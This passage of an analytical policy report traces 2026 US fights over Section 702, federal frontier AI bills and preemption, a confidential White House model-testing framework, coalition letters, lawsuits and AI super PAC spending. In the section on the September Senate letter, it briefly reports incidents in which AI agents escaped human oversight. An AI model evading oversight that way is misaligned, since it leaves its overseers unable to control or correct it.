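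| 18 June | 14 | ARI | Warrant and data broker fix |
| 18 August | 20 | None | Warrant and data broker fix |

The Center for AI Safety signed none of the five. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), which announced the November letter, mentions no catastrophic-risk group, but it names only a few of the 27 signatories.

Some of these absences mean little. The 11 June letter, from Demand Progress (2026), rebuked 42 House Democrats for supporting "Trump's warrantless mass surveillance agenda", and a group that also seeks Republican support would have good reason not to sign. The August letter came from a civil-rights coalition, which may explain why some other groups are missing from it. EFF did not sign in March, though it clearly opposes warrantless surveillance.

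The 1 June letter is a fairer test because it was bipartisan and warned about AI-powered surveillance. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Encode signed it, perhaps because nobody asked them. The warrant requirement may also be harder for people who worry about catastrophe to support, since Section 702 helps the government find hackers and weapons proliferators, and a warrant could slow an investigation that leads to an American. The reform bills reduce this problem by exempting emergencies and some cybersecurity searches. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI accepted the demand anyway, so their signatures are somewhat stronger evidence than those on the March letter.

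ARI also did the clearest work beyond signing by spending staff time on research and publicity for a privacy bill, a modest contribution to the other community's priority. The privacy groups did much more. In April, for instance, Demand Progress Action and Fight for the Future bought a newspaper advertisement attacking Himes in his home state, according to *'This Fight Is Nowhere Near Over,' Privacy Advocates Warn*. Lobbying disclosures for 2026 would show whether any catastrophic-risk group also paid people to work on Section 702.

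Lawmakers have proposed adding to the defence bill both the chip security bill, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports, and the whistleblower protections that Encode endorsed. If the final text contained either measure along with an unreformed Section 702, its supporters would have to decide whether to oppose the whole bill. CDT and Demand Progress, which also backed the whistleblower protections, would face the same choice if those were included.

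## 2026: the fight over a federal frontier AI law

In 2025 Congress offered almost nothing in exchange for preempting state AI laws. In June 2026 two House members proposed barring states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, their proposal included outside audits of the largest developers and compulsory safety plans, both of which catastrophic-risk groups had wanted for years. This was the hardest test the two communities had faced, because a group that defended the states' power to regulate AI might lose the first binding federal rules on frontier models.

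The offer followed a change in Washington's attitude toward AI risk. In March, the White House had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the plan "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a remarkable shift in the debate to that announcement, most visibly among administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks.

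### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft took most of its basic duties from California's SB 53, including the computing and revenue thresholds, the published safety frameworks and the deadlines for reporting incidents. Its penalties were harsher, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

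The draft's audit requirements went further than any state's. Twice a year, each large developer would hire a verifier licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The verifier would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. This would close a gap in the Illinois law, which lets a company with a poor framework pass. A framework would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That standard is vague because there is no agreed way to weigh new medicines against a small chance of an engineered pandemic. The verifier could recommend changes, but the draft did not clearly give any official the power to stop a release.

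Civil-liberties advocates would also have gained from the draft. It protected employees and contractors who reported any breach of federal law connected with AI, so it would cover an engineer who reported a discriminatory hiring tool. But it exempted audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

In exchange, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This ban would cover state laws on small models too, although the federal duties would apply only to frontier models. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their power over how people deploy and use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the ban would override California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarks. It would also replace the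 frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire verifiers, and those duties would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The industry would therefore get three years without state rules in exchange for about two years of full federal ones. During the first year, California would be unable to enforce its own framework requirement, even though the federal one might not yet apply.

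### "Development" and "deployment"

Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, signed by more than 130 organisations, urged congressional leaders to reject the draft. The signatories argued that nobody can separate the development of a model from its deployment. If a state forbids AI products from explaining how to build a bioweapon, or from denying loans on the basis of race, the main way to comply is to train the model differently, so a company could claim that the state was regulating development. The signatories pointed out that the leading developers treat filters added after training as a thin last line of defence. They also cited a California bill on children's use of chatbots, which dealt with deployment but still drew complaints from critics that it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

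This reading of the draft goes somewhat too far. Obernolte and Trahan had preserved any state law on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. A rule about what a product may tell a child fits that description, even if the company has to retrain the model to obey it. A judge would have good reason to focus on what the law regulates rather than how a company chooses to comply.

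The signatories' better argument was that a state attorney general with a small budget might never bring a case if it meant years of litigation against some of the richest companies in the world. This argument did not depend on winning in court. Colorado's retreat in May showed that the fear was realistic.

Access Now, the AI Now Institute and Fight for the Future signed, along with Public Citizen, several large unions and many child-safety groups. The Alliance for Secure AI was the only group focused on advanced AI to sign. But some other groups with that focus opposed the draft separately, so the list of signatures understates the opposition.

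In 2025 Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had seemed open to preemption if serious federal rules came with it. The June draft contained fairly serious rules, but he still called its preemption clause a "generational mistake". ARI also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop the clause. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it did not justify overriding the states. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

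They could have accepted the audits and left other groups to defend state laws on training data and watermarks. They were also protecting their own state laws, which had taken three years to win.

Industry groups opposed the draft as well, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a much narrower preemption clause. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still protect minors, regulate those who deploy or use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The meaning of "new" is unclear, because the summary also names existing laws in California,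 New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

The sponsors also reserved the strictest duties for the biggest companies. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

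The revision shifted most of the harm from preemption onto catastrophic-risk groups, whose frontier laws were now the main target. Civil-liberties advocates still faced a risk from the word "developer". A company that builds hiring software is also a developer, so a court that read the clause broadly might strike down a state rule requiring outside audits for racial bias. Adding a sentence that limits the clause to audits for catastrophic risk would remove most of that danger.

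Reactions were warmer than in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a comment published by Capitol Releases, but also asked for improvements. The sponsors had won over some critics by giving up part of the preemption that the industry wanted.

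### The Senate draft and the September letter

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

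On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals told the Senate what they wanted from such a bill, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and pointed to that summer's incidents in which AI agents had escaped human oversight. They made three demands:

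- The government should set binding safety standards, instead of leaving companies to write their own.
- Independent auditors should evaluate advanced models, and developers should not be able to refuse.
- Federal rules should be a floor that states may exceed.

The signers included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for longer than almost anyone. They also included Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, which have worked mostly on elections, consumer protection and corporate power. In 2023 the Knight Institute and its allies had written to Congress about AI without mentioning extinction. Three years later, several well-known public-interest groups put their names to a sentence about existential risk.

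| Group | Letter against the June draft | September letter to the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU, CDT, EFF, EPIC | Not listed | Not listed |
| Access Now, AI Now Institute, Fight for the Future | Signed | Not listed |
| Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen | Signed | Signed |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Signed | Signed |
| ARI | Not listed, but opposed preemption separately | Signed |
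| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Not listed | Signed |

Only eight of the twenty organisations had also signed the letter against the June draft. Among the large civil-liberties groups in the first row, EPIC had consistently contested preemption since December 2025, and the ACLU had criticised it too. But none of the four endorsed the demand for binding safety standards, and the September letter offered them little, since its signatories mentioned neither surveillance nor discrimination.

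The third demand, that states keep their authority, is the closest catastrophic-risk groups have come to refusing a deal that would hurt an ally, which is the most demanding kind of cooperation. They insisted on it even though the Senate was discussing a duty of care and a power to block models, both stronger than anything in state law. They described the three demands as a minimum but did not promise to oppose a bill that met only the first two, and no senator had published a bill for them to refuse. It is still unknown how they would react to a strong safety bill that overrode state laws.

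### Why a power to block models worries civil libertarians

A person can distrust OpenAI and still not want the Commerce Secretary to decide which models it may release. The Senate's version of that power is unpublished, but the FRONTIER Act contains a similar one, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes in some detail.

The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

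These are decent safeguards, and EFF could have used some of them as a model when it objected to the shutdown rules in SB 1047. Civil libertarians would still have reasons for concern. The secretary could act before a judge reviewed the decision and, in an urgent case, without warning the company. If courts accept EFF's argument in the Anthropic case that a model's output is its developer's speech, an order against releasing a model starts to look like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The power would also apply to any developer above the computing threshold, including a nonprofit that wanted to publish open weights.

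The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic illustrates these worries. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary who wanted to punish a developer could describe a policy dispute as a danger to the public, perhaps using classified evidence. Appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit, which sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic.

Catastrophic-risk researchers can reply that some decisions can't wait for a court. If a model could help its users make a pathogen, a court ruling six months after its weights were released could not undo the damage. This argument strongly supports a fast emergency power, but it doesn't justify leaving judges out until a company sues. Congress could require the secretary to get a judge's approval within a week of using the power, as officials must after an emergency wiretap for foreign intelligence. Catastrophic-risk groups would give up very little by accepting this requirement.

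Civil libertarians also have a reason to prefer a statute to none, because the government was already restricting models without a statutory procedure. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### The confidential testing framework

Days before the House draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Participating companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement.

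It soon became hard to believe that AI companies' cooperation with the government was voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis, argued that the government was licensing models in practice.

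The charge is largely fair. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will treat a request from the same department as an order. In one respect the arrangement was worse than licensing. An ordinary licensing law tells applicants what they must prove and how they can appeal, but the White House finished the framework for its reviews over the summer and decided to keep it confidential.

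The following month, 28 organisations wrote to the White House asking it to publish its AI framework. They disagreed about how far the government should regulate technology, but agreed that Congress needed to see the framework before writing a law. ARI, a lobbying group focused on advanced AI, and CDT, a leading civil-liberties group, organised the letter together, according to Rocco's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*. They jointly recruited the signatories, which takes more work than signing another group's letter.

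They wanted the same document for different reasons. Catastrophic-risk researchers need to know whether the tests could detect a dangerous ability. Civil-liberties advocates need to know whether officials can delay a model for political reasons, and what happens to any user data they see. The government could reasonably keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and some might teach readers about weapons, but that doesn't justify hiding the criteria, the deadlines or the names of the officials who decide. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release the framework.

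### Appeals to the president and the courts

Some catastrophic-risk campaigners wanted Trump to impose compulsory tests without waiting for Congress. In an open letter, a conservative coalition led by Humans First asked for an executive order requiring safety tests and government audits before the most capable models are released. Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight* lists Steve Bannon, Amy Kremer of Humans First, Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the signatories. The signatories compared AI with aviation and nuclear power, where companies do not certify their own products.

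Aviation and nuclear regulators are a reasonable comparison, but they work under statutes that limit their powers. A president who created such a system by executive order could change its rules overnight. By signing, Steinhauser and Van Beek asked for the kind of executive power that the ACLU works to restrain. Civil-liberties advocates would find this harder to accept than the FRONTIER Act, which at least has deadlines and hearings.

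On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits, including the Alliance for Secure AI, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked for an order blocking further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

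Public Citizen is not a civil-liberties group in the usual sense, but in this case it devoted its lawyers' time to the catastrophic-risk movement's most ambitious demand, a halt to frontier development. That was a larger commitment than any of the year's letters required.

The suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice, and most of the harm these plaintiffs fear has not happened yet. A judge may also hesitate to stop an industry's research while Congress is debating how to regulate it. The suit could leave the public knowing less about the risks, because if executives' warnings become evidence against their companies, the companies' lawyers will tell them to stop giving any. For civil libertarians, though, a lawsuit has one advantage over an executive order: the plaintiffs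 must prove their case in public to a judge whom neither side controls.

### The position in December 2026

Neither house of Congress has passed a frontier AI bill. The Senate talks ran into trouble almost as soon as their terms became public. On 9 September, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, who had helped to remove the 2025 moratorium, aired her concerns (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Semafor that he was frustrated and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

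The House bill has moved towards the coalition's position. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. This is almost exactly what the September signatories had asked for. They may have influenced her, but the election is the more likely cause, since Democrats had just won both chambers and no longer needed to give Republicans as much. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", which the outline leaves open. If courts decide, companies could still tie up state laws in litigation, as the June signatories had warned.

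The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. It will then need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the threat of a veto should push Congress towards light regulation. The White House was already sceptical of strict duties on companies in June, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and it has tried for a year to override state laws. A bill that only sets minimum standards and lets states go further gives the president little reason to sign. Trahan and her allies may therefore have to offer some preemption again in 2027, and catastrophic-risk groups would have to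 decide how much to accept.

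## Who signed, who stayed away and who pays

How catastrophic-risk groups respond to a new offer of preemption in 2027 will depend partly on their allies and funders. The fullest public record of their allies is the signatures on letters to Congress and the White House.

### Eight letters

The table below covers eight letters that organisations signed in 2025 and 2026. It leaves out the 2023 call for a pause and the 2023 statement on extinction because individuals signed those, and an employee's signature doesn't commit an employer.

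For this count, a civil-liberties group works mainly on privacy, free expression, due process, or limits on policing and surveillance, and a catastrophic-risk group works mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. Unions, consumer groups, and civil-rights groups that work mainly on equal treatment count only towards the total. Counting those civil-rights groups as civil-liberties groups would more than double the civil-liberties figure on some letters.

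| Date | Demand | Signatory organisations | Civil-liberties groups | Catastrophic-risk groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Drop the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | 141 | 9 | 2 |
| 30 June 2025 | Reject the five-year compromise | more than 130 | 4 | 3 |
| 19 November 2025 | Keep preemption out of the defence bill | 255 | 12 | 2 |
| 19 March 2026 | Close the data broker loophole | 133 | 18 | 3 |
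| 18 June 2026 | Require warrants and close the data broker loophole | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| 18 June 2026 | Reject the Great American AI Act | 138 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 September 2026 | Publish the White House testing framework | 28 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 September 2026 | Set binding federal safety standards | 20 | 0 | 7 |

Some groups are hard to classify. Encode is a bridging organisation, but it counts as a catastrophic-risk group because its best-known bills concern frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) works on more than extinction risk, but counts as one for a similar reason. Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute defend privacy among many other things, so they count as neither civil-liberties nor catastrophic-risk groups. Guardrails Action, which signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act, also counts as neither. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*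 (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, which could describe either a progressive group or an AI safety group. The count leaves out one November signatory listed only as "NCAC", which may be the National Coalition Against Censorship.

The 16 September letter, in the last row, has no civil-liberties signatories, while every other letter has at least three. Its small size doesn't explain this, because the June surveillance letter has at least three with only 14 names in all.

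A group's absence from a letter does not necessarily mean it disagreed. EFF signed none of the eight letters, not even the March one on surveillance, although it plainly agrees with that letter's aim. The ACLU signed only the March letter. EPIC signed four of the eight, but its absences are also hard to interpret. When two of the letters went to Congress on 18 June 2026, EPIC signed the one on surveillance but not the one on preemption, even though it had been fighting preemption for months. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute advertised against the moratorium in 2025 but did not sign the May letter.

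CDT's absence on 16 September is a little more informative. A week earlier it had organised a letter with ARI, and the Alliance for Secure AI had signed that one too, so CDT is willing to sign alongside catastrophic-risk groups. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the two organisers and their 26 co-signatories argued that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture" and put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. Both communities could make that argument about concentrated power, but they could not both call for binding standards. CDT probably stayed away because of that demand, unless nobody asked it to sign.

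Civil-rights groups also have their own convener, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations. It led the separate civil-rights letter against the moratorium that Axios reported in June 2025. In July 2026, it wrote to a commission of House Democrats with its demands for an AI law, including mandatory bias testing and a statute on disparate impact, which would make organisations liable for practices that disadvantage a protected group even without intent (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026). The September signatories asked for neither. The clearest demand the two letters share is that Congress should not override stronger state laws.

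### The groups in the middle

Demand Progress, or its lobbying arm Demand Progress Action, is the only organisation that signed all eight letters. It convened the November letter, according to its *250+ Orgs to Congress*, and says it also convened the June letter against the Great American AI Act. It convened the March letter with the Project On Government Oversight and is listed first on the Demand Progress letter of May 2025. ARI led, published or publicised the other four. The sample may exaggerate the importance of both organisations, because groups that convene letters also post them online, where they are easy to find.

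Even fewer groups form the link on the catastrophic-risk side. The first seven letters carry 14 signatures from catastrophic-risk groups. Encode, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI each signed four of the letters, and the Future of Life Institute signed two. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project and the research nonprofit FAR.AI signed only the letter of 16 September. Without Encode, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, five of the first seven letters would have had no signature from a catastrophic-risk group.

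All three are campaigning organisations. Researchers sometimes join these coalitions as individuals, as Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo did when they signed the December 2025 whistleblower letter published by Transparency International U.S. None of the ten organisations on that letter works mainly on catastrophic risk, so counting only organisations would leave out these researchers.

Without Demand Progress, the first seven letters would still have had signatories from both communities, but someone else would have had to draft several of them and recruit more than a hundred groups each time. Drafting and recruiting matter more than adding a signature, as the Wisconsin network of unions and environmental groups found when union support declined.

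Others could take over some of the work. The Consumer Federation of America signed seven of the eight letters, Public Citizen signed five, and CDT and ARI have already organised a letter together. Letters against preemption would probably continue after the change because every signatory has its own state laws to protect. Catastrophic-risk groups have less at stake in surveillance law, so they would be more likely to stop signing letters on that subject.

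### What a signature is worth

Signing an open letter takes little effort, and organisers don't always check the signatures carefully. The letter that Check My Ads and 137 others signed against the Great American AI Act lists the Minnesota House of Representatives and the Minnesota State Senate. Neither chamber is likely to have voted to join, so individual members or staff presumably filled in a form. Other signatories appear only as web addresses. The November list from Demand Progress includes Cornell University, the University of Essex and New York City Public Schools, probably because someone who works at each one signed.

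Readers also cannot tell from a signature which sentence persuaded the signatory. An arts council that signed the November letter has not taken a position on bioweapons just because one clause mentions them.

A lawsuit is much better evidence of commitment. The nonprofits behind the suit announced in Common Dreams' *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) need lawyers, possibly for years, and the defendants can demand documents from them. OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025 gave some idea of how unpleasant that can be.

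### Who funds the two communities

The two communities have mostly relied on different donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been a major funder of work on catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute received its largest gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who donated cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million. Critics of the institute usually point to the gifts from Elon Musk in 2015 and from his foundation in 2021, but Buterin's gift was more than forty times those two combined. Its size weakens the charge that the institute depends on Musk, though it means the institute depends on one very rich man's decision to give.

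The ACLU and EFF rely heavily on individual donors, while CDT takes money from technology companies as well as foundations. The Ford and MacArthur foundations support research on present harms. In October 2025 they and eight other funders announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give people more say over AI. One of the ten, the Omidyar Network, has also funded Encode, so it is one of the few visible donors to both communities.

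Money for work on concentrated power could bring the communities closer. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects to reduce the concentration of power through AI. That is a useful sum for a small privacy group, but well under 1 percent of the Buterin gift. A group that accepted such a grant would also risk shifting its demands to suit a richer partner, a problem Phinney described in her study of advocates for the poor.

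### AI companies and the 2026 elections

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political nonprofit that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded in 2025. Dario Amodei personally gave another $1 million. The group campaigns for transparency at frontier companies and export controls on chips, and against preemption. Carson leads both Public First Action, which has taken money from a frontier developer, and ARI, which organises letters with CDT.

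Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, is on the other side. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. The phrase "backed by OpenAI" needs some care, because much of the network's money came from an OpenAI executive or from investors in the company, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of the spending for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

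The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about $23 million of it from Public First, which favours regulation. They spent $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Public First spent about $13 million supporting him, which leaves roughly $8 million from the industry's network against him. Bores lost in June even though Public First outspent the industry's network in his race. Bot Mutiny reports that he told The Intercept the money had drawn attention to AI. Public First also spent $3.5 million supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, for a House seat.

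Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million in cash. According to Bot Mutiny, it had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans that AI super PACs supported lost in November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". This is an overstatement, because Democrats won both chambers and many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

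Some of the groups that came together on the letters have also united against Leading the Future. In April the Tech Oversight Project and 13 organisations working on children's safety, disability rights, technology and AI safety asked several House Democrats to disavow the network's endorsement. The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) cites the network's links to the Trump administration and support for preemption.

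### Does the money damage trust?

Critics of Anthropic suspect that it favours regulation because its rivals would find compliance harder. The company's $20 million gift to Public First Action exposes the groups around Carson to the same suspicion. Anthropic later said the money could not pay for election advertisements. That restriction addresses concerns about buying elections, but a company can benefit just as much from lobbying for rules that suit it.

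So far, the gift has not driven civil-liberties groups away. EPIC and CDT signed ARI's surveillance letter in June, four months after the donation, and CDT organised the September letter with ARI. But neither letter tested the relationship very hard, because Anthropic has little to lose from warrant rules and Amodei had publicly endorsed closing the data broker loophole. A licensing law would be a better test, because CDT or EFF could reasonably ask who would profit from it if ARI sought their support.

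Election money also affects which allies catastrophic-risk groups look for. CDT, EFF and EPIC are charities, which American law bars from supporting candidates. Public First Action can support candidates, but its stated priorities do not include warrants, police use of AI or discrimination. One of its first advertisements praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety. Candidates can win such support without taking a position on surveillance, so catastrophic-risk campaigners have more reason to court child-safety groups than the ACLU.
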